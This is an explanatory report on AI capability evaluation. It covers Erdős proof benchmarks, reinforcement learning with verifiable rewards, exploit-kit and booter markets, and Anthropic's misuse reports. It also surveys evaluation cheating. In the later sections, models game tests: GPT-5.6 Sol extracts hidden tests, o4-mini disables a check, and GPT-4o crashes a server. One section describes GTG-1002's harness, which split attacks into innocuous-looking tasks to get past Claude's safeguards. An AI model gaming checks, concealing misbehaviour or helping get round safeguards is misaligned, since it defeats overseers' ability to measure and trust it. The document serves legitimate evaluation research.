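A set of unsolved mathematics problems shows how far a current model can get with a nearly perfect verifier. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures posed or popularized by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

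A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checker ran in a separate environment that the model could not alter. It accepted only a proof or disproof of the exact original statement, with no added assumptions, so a model could not pass by writing persuasively or by proving something easier.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI ran further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, the model solved 5.

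The three additional solutions cost nearly $70,000 each, since the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. One of the three didn't require more attempts. GPT-6 Astra had already disproved that conjecture in the benchmark run, but at $405 the disproof cost too much to count. Evaluators who want to know what a well-funded attacker could do therefore have to vary both the number of attempts and the budget for each.

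Success rates on repeated attempts were also uneven across conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. If every completed attempt had had the same chance of success, about 7%, these 14 successes would have been spread over roughly 13 conjectures instead of five.

The model also made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and solved none. That is only about three attempts per conjecture, and three failures on a conjecture rule out only success rates above 63%. Some of the failures may also have come from having to write the proof in Lean, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to formalize it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme case, an 18-page disproof of another Erdős conjecture that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean.

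By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI solved many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs that month. Someone who had concluded in September that AI could not solve the other 63 would have been wrong about at least some of them within weeks.

Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI solutions usually give "a numerator without a denominator", because companies publish successes but not failures. After an earlier set of ten results from OpenAI, eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had acknowledged failing on other major problems but hadn't said how many. The number of failures matters for estimating how often a model succeeds and at what cost. It matters less for testing a claim that a model can't do something, because one verified solution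 refutes that claim.

### Whether training adds abilities or makes rare successes common

Developers also use verifiers in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the ones that passed more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes its rare successes common. The question matters to evaluators because a claim that a model can't do something has to hold even if someone trains the model further.

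Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had focused the models on solutions they could already produce and made them less likely to find some others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect for Qwen3-14B. After training, its success rate rose by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts.

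In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k credits right answers reached through wrong reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A language model judged the reasoning, although the researchers checked its reliability by hand.

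Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. They found the same pattern in coding, where guessing is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. They also read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them.

The training method itself explains why it adds little on the hardest problems. A common version compares each answer's score with the average for its group:

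advantage = (score − group average) / spread of scores in the group

If every answer in the group fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, all the answers fail in about 96% of groups of eight. At a 10% success rate, this falls to about 43%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by showing the model a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability before each round of reinforcement learning. Across five small models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues, who had also found that a model could learn to solve new problems from a stronger model's solutions.

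Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned single functions such as *f* and *g*. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), which the earlier training had excluded. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the models went on to handle more numbers and new calculation structures. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had improved on separate mathematics skills did not reliably combine them, and they scored near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

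Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and tasks with clear right answers, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result. Both sides give evaluators reason to make many attempts. If a model succeeds once in 256 tries, further training could well make it succeed routinely. If it never succeeds but has all the component skills, training might still teach it to combine them, so its failures are weak evidence of what it could do after more training. A developer that publishes a model's weights should also test the version from before reinforcement learning, which may solve problems that the finished model no longer does.

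### Where an attacker gets a verifier, and what failure costs

An attacker can often check whether a software attack worked, for example by seeing whether an exploit gives control of the program or whether a guessed password is accepted. If each attempt takes a minute, an agent can make 1,000 attempts in under 17 hours, and several copies working in parallel can finish sooner.

Laboratory work is much slower to check. If one attempt takes two weeks, 1,000 attempts in a row take about 38 years, and running them in parallel requires more equipment, materials and trained people. The experimenter may also need special measurements to find out whether an attempt worked. Prediction software gives faster answers, but they can be wrong. The synthesis planner ReTRACE scores its own routes, but chemists still had to revise both plans they carried out.

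The number of useful attempts also depends on what happens after a failure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI tested the whole attack instead of multiplying success rates for separate steps. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and got through 22 steps on average. At a 30% success rate, three independent attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one takeover.

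AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 runs. With only ten runs per checkpoint, the gap between the two could be due to chance. However, the later checkpoint also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 runs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes the later version as much stronger, so the improvement was probably real. An inability claim based on the earlier checkpoint would not have covered the later one, even though both had the same name.

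Token budgets also affected these results. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on the ranges, and performance was still improving at that limit. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI deliberately capped runs at 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that cap, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agent paid no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, a failed attempt can lead the defenders to block the attacker or fix the weakness. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success and a separate chance *d* of getting the attacker locked out for good. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

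*p* / (*p* + *d*)

With *p* at 0.5% and *d* at 2%, the chance of success is at most 20%, however many attempts the model makes. Without the risk of a lockout, the chance of success within 1,000 attempts would be 99.3%.

An evaluator can't apply the lower figure to every software attack, because attackers can often practice where nobody is watching. If the target company uses a program that anyone can download, the agent can fail thousands of times on the attacker's computer, then use only a working exploit on the real network. The agent has less chance to practice when stealing a password from a particular employee, because each unconvincing email may alert that employee.

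## Checking whether someone has already packaged the skill, as exploit kits did

An attacker can skip the search for a working exploit by using one that someone else has already found and tested. Criminals have bought and rented packaged exploits since at least 2006, so people have long carried out attacks without having all the skills involved.

### How attackers came to rent skills

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe how this market developed in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. In the 1980s, a small number of fairly skilled hackers built their own tools. In the 1990s, newcomers started out using other people's tools, often with little idea of how they worked. The tools were hard to use, so people began to charge for help with them. Eventually it became more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service.

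An *exploit kit* is a software package that attacks the browsers of people who visit a web page. It checks which software each visitor has, tries a suitable exploit and, if that works, installs the program the customer has chosen. MPack was an early example from 2006. Customers could also rent Blackhole, the most popular kit in 2012, as a server with a management page, and its author kept the exploits up to date.

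*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard et al., 2012) reports that Blackhole cost between $50 for an hour and $500 for a month, including support. Customers had to bring victims to the page themselves or pay someone else to do it. One service paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visitors and sent the visitors to a Blackhole server.

At those prices, a customer who rented Blackhole for a month and bought 100,000 visits would have spent at most about $800. Grier and colleagues cite success rates of 9% to 14%, taken from screenshots of the kit's management page. At 9%, the customer would have infected 9,000 computers for about 9 cents each without understanding any of the flaws the kit exploited.

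*Booters* are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the price at around $20 for a month of unlimited use. The attacks usually last five to ten minutes and are often too weak to shut down a major site, but they can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server. Teenagers have used them to disrupt online school exams. Some booters rent their attack capacity from larger ones. *Booting the booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) found that the business depends on server managers with mid-level technical skills, who do tedious, low-status work.

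Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, has a similar division of labor. The developers write the program and often run the payment site, while customers called affiliates break into networks and share the ransom with the developers. An affiliate therefore doesn't need to know how to write encryption software.

### How many attacks used a kit

Grier and colleagues measured the use of exploit kits in spring 2012. They collected about 77,000 malicious web addresses, mainly from Google's Safe Browsing service. These led to more than 10,000 different malicious programs, which the researchers ran in a sealed environment and sorted into 32 families.

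More than 47% of the web domains where victims started led to an exploit kit, and Blackhole alone accounted for 28%. Another 49% led directly to a malicious program, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved. Kits were therefore involved with at least about half of these domains, and possibly nearly all. The figures don't measure what share of infections came from kits, because a domain with ten visitors counts as much as one with 10,000.

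In 2012, a would-be bank thief who couldn't write a browser exploit could have rented the Blackhole exploit kit for $500 and used it to infect thousands of computers. An evaluator who tested only whether the thief could write an exploit might have wrongly concluded that he couldn't carry out such an attack. According to Krebs on Security's *‘Blackhole’ Exploit Kit Author Gets 7 Years* (2016), most Blackhole customers used the kit to build networks of computers infected with Zeus and Citadel, programs that steal from bank accounts. Some customers may have been able to write their own exploits, but a test of that skill could not have shown who could carry out these attacks.

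Even Blackhole's author bought some exploits from other people. Krebs on Security (2013) reports that he worked with a broker who had $100,000 to spend on previously unknown flaws. These went into a more exclusive kit called Cool, which cost $10,000 a month.

### What customers still depended on

Exploit kits worked mainly on known flaws in software the victim had not updated. At the success rates Grier and colleagues cite, roughly nine in ten visitors escaped infection. Those rates were good enough for mass attackers, who use a fixed set of exploits against everyone. According to ;login: (2018), a magazine for computing professionals, targeted attackers choose exploits to suit the system they want to enter.

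Customers also depended on the people who maintained the kits. Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, in October 2013. Cisco Talos, a security research group, last saw high levels of Blackhole activity on October 9, before it fell to almost zero. By then the kit's exploits were about a week and a half old, and new ones had arrived more often before the arrest. SecurityWeek's *Blackhole Exploit Kit Use Falls Off After Arrest* reports that spam campaigns using the kit had not recovered two weeks later.

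These reports show a collapse in the use of Blackhole, but not in attacks as a whole. *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators* (Lemos, 2013) reported that experts expected little effect on the criminal underground. Customers could move to other kits, and the broker who had worked with Paunch soon announced a budget of $450,000, more than double the previous one. Several kits were still competing in 2016. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) lists an Adobe Flash flaw that Angler, Neutrino and Magnitude all used, so removing one kit would not have taken that exploit off the market.

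Booters recovered faster. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the largest booters, which shut down about half of the booters then operating. Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023. Vu and colleagues, who worked with the police, found that more than half of the sites from the first seizure came back, in a median of one day, and that all the sites from the second came back, in a median of two days.

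The returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The first seizure reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the second had little effect. The overall reduction lasted six weeks at most, though some operators left the market. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), the researchers' summary, argues that police probably can't eliminate booters but can keep the market unstable enough to put off casual users. A claim that an attacker can't obtain a skill because police have closed the service might therefore be true for only a few weeks.

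Other parts of the crime can remain difficult even when the technical skill is cheap to buy. Someone who steals bank details still has to turn them into money without getting caught. Hughes and colleagues describe cashing out, administration and customer management as the "boring" logistical work that keeps many criminal businesses from growing. Criminals sell some of these services too, so evaluators have to ask who could supply each missing skill rather than assume that this work will stop an attacker.

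### A ransomware seller who seemed to depend on Claude

A language model can supply a missing skill much as a kit's author does. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller in the United Kingdom who used Claude to develop and market ransomware. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, with packages priced from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller seemed unable to build the complex parts or fix problems without AI, and it banned the account.

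If Anthropic is right, a test of the seller's own programming skill would have wrongly suggested that they couldn't produce working ransomware. But Anthropic inferred the lack of skill from requests for help, and skilled programmers also ask for help to save time. In another case in the same report, a developer with strong knowledge of Windows relied heavily on Claude to write malware, so heavy use of a model is not enough to show that someone lacks the skill.

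The report also doesn't give the number of buyers or victims. It shows that someone offered the product for sale, but not that buyers used it successfully. Buyers would still have had to get into a victim's computer and collect the ransom.

Hughes and colleagues give a more skeptical account of the wider market. They studied early evidence of AI use in a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from criminal forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. People with few skills got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had. Most of the benefit went to people who could already program, who used AI mainly for general software work. The clearest disruption was in running fake accounts and in online fraud.

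This conflicts with Anthropic's broader claim that AI has effectively removed the technical barrier to making ransomware. Both findings about individuals could still be true, since one unskilled seller might have used Claude to build a product even if most beginners found scripts more useful. If such a seller succeeds, the buyers may not need to use AI. Forum posts may also miss people who work alone or don't discuss their methods.

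Hughes and colleagues also argue that talk of existential danger from AI helps companies attract investment by making their technology look more powerful. Anthropic's report is about actual misuse, but the company chose which cases to publish, and only Anthropic had the full record of the conversations.

### Standard tools run by a model

In the ransomware case, a model supplied skills to a person, but in a later espionage campaign the model itself relied partly on ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

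The operators ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside a harness they had built. The harness split each attack into smaller tasks that looked legitimate by themselves, and the operators claimed to be doing defensive security testing. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers already use. The group's own code mainly connected these tools so that Claude could run them and combine the results.

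Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare an attack on it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. People also chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep.

Claude sometimes invented findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. An evaluator who tested Claude alone might have concluded from these errors that it couldn't take part in a successful intrusion, but the campaign had people who could catch them.

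Claude also wrote some attack code itself, so the case does not show that it lacked the skill to write exploits. The case also does not show that a beginner could have run the campaign, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the 80% to 90% figure covers tactical work but not building the harness. Anthropic nevertheless suggests that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale.

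Hughes and colleagues give reason to doubt that this would happen quickly in ordinary cybercrime, where they found little disruption of technical work. But their study excludes state groups, so it does not contradict Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. They also note that criminals rarely invent advanced techniques but are good at adapting what governments and industry have developed, so a method that starts with a state group could still reach criminals later.

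Outsiders would find the account of the campaign hard to verify, because Anthropic's report doesn't name the victims or include technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own records. The report also recommends that security teams use AI for defense, a market Anthropic sells to.

### Whether suppliers are becoming less necessary

Anthropic has since published a wider analysis of the accounts it banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 of these accounts from March 2025 to March 2026 and gave each a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation.

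GTG-1002 used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but received the highest possible score. Guru and colleagues say the main difference was how the group connected the steps and let the model act on the results. A test that scores each technique separately could miss that difference.

The score is Anthropic's own, and it measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack succeeded. The study also leaves out accounts that Anthropic didn't catch or couldn't describe in enough detail. So the weak correlation doesn't show that skill has little effect on whether attacks succeed.

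*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) claims that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated. Free agent frameworks now provide much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build. Some attackers also used stolen access keys, so they didn't need their own AI accounts.

The same report describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that had Claude search for new software flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Two of the operators were undergraduates with relevant background. Both were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job.

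If other groups can do the same, the market for exploit kits becomes a less reliable guide to the limits on AI-assisted attacks. Paunch's customers depended on him for updates, and he relied on a broker for some of the new flaws. A group that finds its own flaws with a model has fewer suppliers for police to arrest, and updating software does not protect victims from a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A developer can cut off the group's access to the model once it detects the misuse, but not if the group runs a capable model on its own computers.

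### Looking for a supplier for each missing skill

For each sub-skill that a model fails, evaluators should ask whether a tool, a service, a person or another model could supply it, and whether the people in the threat model could use that supplier. A lone teenager could afford a $20 booter subscription but probably not the $10,000 Cool kit, whose author also restricted who could get it.

| Possible supplier | Example | What the attacker still needs |
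|---|---|---|
| A tool | The open-source programs in GTG-1002's harness | An agent that can run them and use the results |
| A service | Blackhole, at $500 a month | Money, visitors and victims with outdated software |
| A person | GTG-1002's operators, who checked Claude's findings | Someone with enough knowledge to spot false results |
| Another model | Claude, which wrote code for the ransomware seller | Access to the model and a way around its safeguards |

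In the last case, the user was a person, but a weaker model could pass the same work to a stronger one. The weaker model might not have to reveal the purpose of the work, since GTG-1002's harness gave Claude tasks that looked harmless by themselves. Testing each model alone would miss what the two could do together.

Once evaluators have found a plausible supplier, they can include it in the test. Suppose a model fails to write a working exploit for any of 50 practice computers. The evaluators then give it a public collection of exploits, and it gets into 8 of them, all running outdated software. The model still can't write exploits, but an attacker who will accept any victim with outdated software doesn't need it to. If the threat model is an attack on one fully updated network, the eight successes are much weaker evidence of danger, and the evaluators would have to ask whether the attacker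 could buy a new exploit or get one from another model.

Evaluators shouldn't buy from criminals, so they can't always include the real supplier in a test. They can use a harmless substitute, such as a practice network with an entry point already open, in place of the access an attacker would buy. If the model then completes the rest of the attack, its failure to break in by itself gives little reassurance about attackers who could buy that access. If the model still fails, the evaluators can look for the step that stopped it and ask who could supply that step.

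## Deciding whether a pass by an unplanned route counts as capability

When an agent passes a test by a route nobody planned, the evaluators can score the run as a failure, discard it or count it as a success. Suppose that in ten runs on a set of long tasks, an agent passes three as intended, fails three and passes four by reading hidden answers. If the evaluators score those four as failures, the agent's success rate is 30%. If they discard them, it is three out of six, or 50%. If they count them as successes, it is 70%.

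### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice made a much bigger difference when the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers run an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve of success against human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

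In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

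| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method scores cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

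METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which rules out the highest figure. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval for that estimate is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them also assumes that the model would have done about as well on those runs as on the others, which is doubtful if agents cheat more when they are stuck. Scoring the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have succeeded on any of them without cheating.

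METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

METR's policy is to publish a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it is confident in, and in early September its tracker still had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented newer METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and said that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should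 help METR measure longer horizons, but its testers will still have to decide how to score a run in which the model read the answer.

### The case for each way of scoring

The best reason to exclude these passes is that the score then measures the intended skill. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this *protocol validity*, meaning that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needs that capability to succeed.

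One of their examples is a test in which an agent has to work out from data which variables cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, and a method that used this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The method would not help with data in any other order, so anyone who counted that pass would greatly overestimate the agent's ability to work out causes. Counting such passes also makes comparisons between models unfair, because it penalizes models that keep to the intent of the instructions, as CAISI's *Background* notes.

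The best reason to count such passes is that a real attacker doesn't have to follow a test's rules. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that if the rules forbid legitimate strategies, the result may not show what a model could do in a realistic setting. Cheating can also take skill. GPT-5.6 Sol had to do some hacking to extract the hidden tests through its submissions. That doesn't show that it can do 270-hour software projects, but someone assessing cyberattack risk would want to know about it and wouldn't learn of it from a score of zero.

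Evaluators can also report results with and without counting these passes. METR's three estimates show how much its result depended on the scoring rule, which readers couldn't have seen from a single figure of 11.3 hours. But a range from 11 to more than 270 hours is little help to a developer deciding whether to release a model, so someone still has to decide which passes matter for a particular threat.

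### CAISI's definition and the crashed server

Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. The model does not have to break an explicit rule or know that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI argues that only the evaluator's intent matters to whether a measurement is valid.

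CAISI divides cheating into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the realistic setting. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. For example, o4-mini had to fix a bug in which duplicate entries caused a built-in check to fail. It disabled the check instead of removing the duplicates, and CAISI found the tests passed.

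CAISI found the most successful cheating in its internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web software. Each flaw is listed in a public catalogue as a *CVE*. The agent has to exploit a particular CVE and demonstrate the exploit by causing a specific effect on a practice server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. On one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use the flaw to send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

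In at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench runs, the agent passed by crashing the server in this way instead of exploiting the specified CVE. These runs did not show the skill CAISI wanted to test. CAISI had not told the models they must exploit that CVE, so it added that rule and now scores a crash by any other means as a failure.

But crashing a server is also a real attack, and *CVE-Bench* (2025) lists denial of service among its attack targets. If the threat model is someone knocking a hospital's website offline, an evaluator has reason to count these runs as successes, at least against servers as easy to overwhelm as the practice server. This ability may not add much to the threat, though, since anyone can already rent a booter, a service that floods websites with traffic, for about $20 a month.

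### Three questions about the route

For someone assessing a threat, the intended skill matters because an attacker could use it to cause harm. A pass by another route is equally relevant if an attacker could cause the same harm that way. There are three ways this can fail: the route may exist only in the test, it may work only on that one target, or it may raise the score without causing any harm. An evaluator can therefore ask:

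1. Would the route exist in the threat model?
2. Would it work on a new target?
3. Does it reach the harm, or only the score?

If the answers show that an attacker could use the route, the pass should count toward the target capability, even if the agent never used the sub-skill. If the route fails on any question, the pass shows neither that the agent has the target capability nor that it lacks it, so the evaluators should block the route and rerun the test, as they would if the agent had looked up the answer.

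| Route | In the threat model? | Works on a new target? | Reaches the harm? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag copied from a walkthrough | No | No | No | Block access and rerun |
| Published fix for a known flaw | Yes, if some targets lack the update | Yes, on those targets | Only if the agent turns it into an attack | Test that step |
| Tampered grader | Usually not | No | No | Repair the grader and rerun |
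| Program that does the arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the attack | Count it |

The arithmetic program is the easiest case because an attacker's agent can also run it, and it will work just as well with another target's numbers.

A flag looked up in a walkthrough doesn't count, because the walkthrough exists only for that exercise and a company under attack hasn't published instructions for getting its secrets. Other web searches for a secret can count. People post stolen passwords online, so an agent that finds a company's working password in an old leak has used a route that real attackers have.

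Whether copying a published fix counts as capability depends on the threat. If the threat requires finding new flaws, the agent will have no fix to copy. But if the attacker targets computers that lack the latest update, as users of exploit kits did, the attacker can learn from the fix what was wrong with the old version. Copying a fix into a project doesn't show that the agent can carry out such an attack, so evaluators would have to give it the fix and test whether it can break into a machine that lacks the update.

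Tampering with a grader usually affects only the score. When o4-mini disabled the check, the bug was still there. But if the threat model is an AI system that deceives its overseers, defeating their checks is part of the harm. The same run could then count as a failure on a coding test and as evidence of a capability for sabotage. METR similarly scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as failures in its standard estimate and also reported cheating and concealing misbehavior among the model's undesirable tendencies.

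A route can also fail for one threat and work for another. In one of Shao and colleagues' constructed tests, an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The test generated its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found one that reproduced what it had seen, and then it chose the best option every time. This isn't evidence that the agent can learn from experience, which such a test is meant to measure. But attackers have broken real encryption that used predictable random numbers, so a security assessor might reasonably give the agent some credit.

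### How audits separate earned and unearned passes

To answer the three questions, evaluators have to know which route the agent took, but there are usually too many transcripts for people to read. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to audit 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. A program first flagged suspicious actions, such as searches of a project's history. One model then judged the run, a second tried to overturn the verdict, and another model decided if they disagreed.

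The audit labeled each pass as legitimate, unearned or an unearned violation. A violation required evidence that the agent had knowingly used a way around the test and had affected or tried to affect its grade. In one case, the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer. Instead of doing the intended calculation, it made up a number that produced an answer starting with those characters.

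Luo and colleagues checked the method on 39 runs, which two of them labeled independently. The two agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 runs (87%), but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, probably because most of the runs had the same label. When they used all three labels, they agreed on 31 runs, and the automated audit gave the same label in all 31.

That is a good result, but the cases two people agree on are probably the easiest. Even for those, 31 correct verdicts in a row rule out only error rates above about 9%. One of the two people was also consistently harsher, so some of the disagreement was about where to set the threshold.

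An unearned pass can still show a useful ability. One agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one, so Luo and colleagues labeled the pass unearned. An evaluator who wanted to know whether the agent could write tests should count it, because nothing about putting them in a new file would stop the tests from working on another project.

Shao and colleagues built a similar tool called HackDetect. For each run, it looks for something that gave the agent an unintended way to score, then checks whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The last step can find a false pass even when the agent did nothing clever, as in one benchmark where an empty submission got full marks.

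When a comparison without the shortcut is available, Shao and colleagues calculate how much it inflated the score:

*G* = score with the shortcut − score without it

In five cases with such a comparison, *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases were selected, so they show how large the effect can be but not its typical size.

They tested the tool on 53 hand-labeled runs from Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific problems. It caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from the source paper, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. It flagged 67% of all 494 passing runs. If its error rates were the same across those runs, the agent would have copied in about 82% of them, though a sample of 53 allows only a rough correction.

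Shao and colleagues treat these passes as misleading because the benchmark is meant to test independent derivation. For an inability claim, however, whether copying a published method counts as capability depends on the threat, as it does when a model recalls one. An audit that sorts passes by what the test's designers intended can't determine which passes count, so an evaluator has to review the flagged runs against the threat model.

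A rerun can then show what the agent can do without the shortcut. On one task, three models passed by downloading a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. Luo and colleagues blocked network access and gave each model three new attempts. Claude Fable 5 passed once without the shortcut, and the other eight attempts failed. Scoring the original passes as failures would therefore have wrongly ruled out the capability in Fable 5. The other two models may also be able to do the task, since three failures are only weak evidence that a model can't.

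Blocking one route can leave another open. On another task, Luo and colleagues removed the answer from the project's history and confirmed that the recorded trick no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, which repeating the old trick alone would not have revealed. An agent found the copy in one of seven new attempts.

### What ImpossibleBench measures

ImpossibleBench avoids having to decide which passes are legitimate. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed coding tasks so that no program can both follow the instructions and pass the tests. Any pass must therefore exploit the evaluation, as Luo and colleagues explain. According to CAISI's summary, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

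The benchmark measures a model's tendency to cheat, not its ability to do the original tasks. A model that cheats on every impossible task might still solve every ordinary one honestly. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to check the model's passes on other tests more carefully, but not to mark them all as failures.

Other tests of this tendency also show large differences between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that results on CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in 2026, range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

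The same model can also cheat much more often on one test than on another. Luo and colleagues cite earlier METR results in which o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested this may be partly because agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. METR's time-horizon suite includes tasks from both sets, so whether evaluators discard cheating runs, fail them or count them as passes can greatly change the results on some tasks and barely affect others.

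## Building an inability claim that allows for other routes

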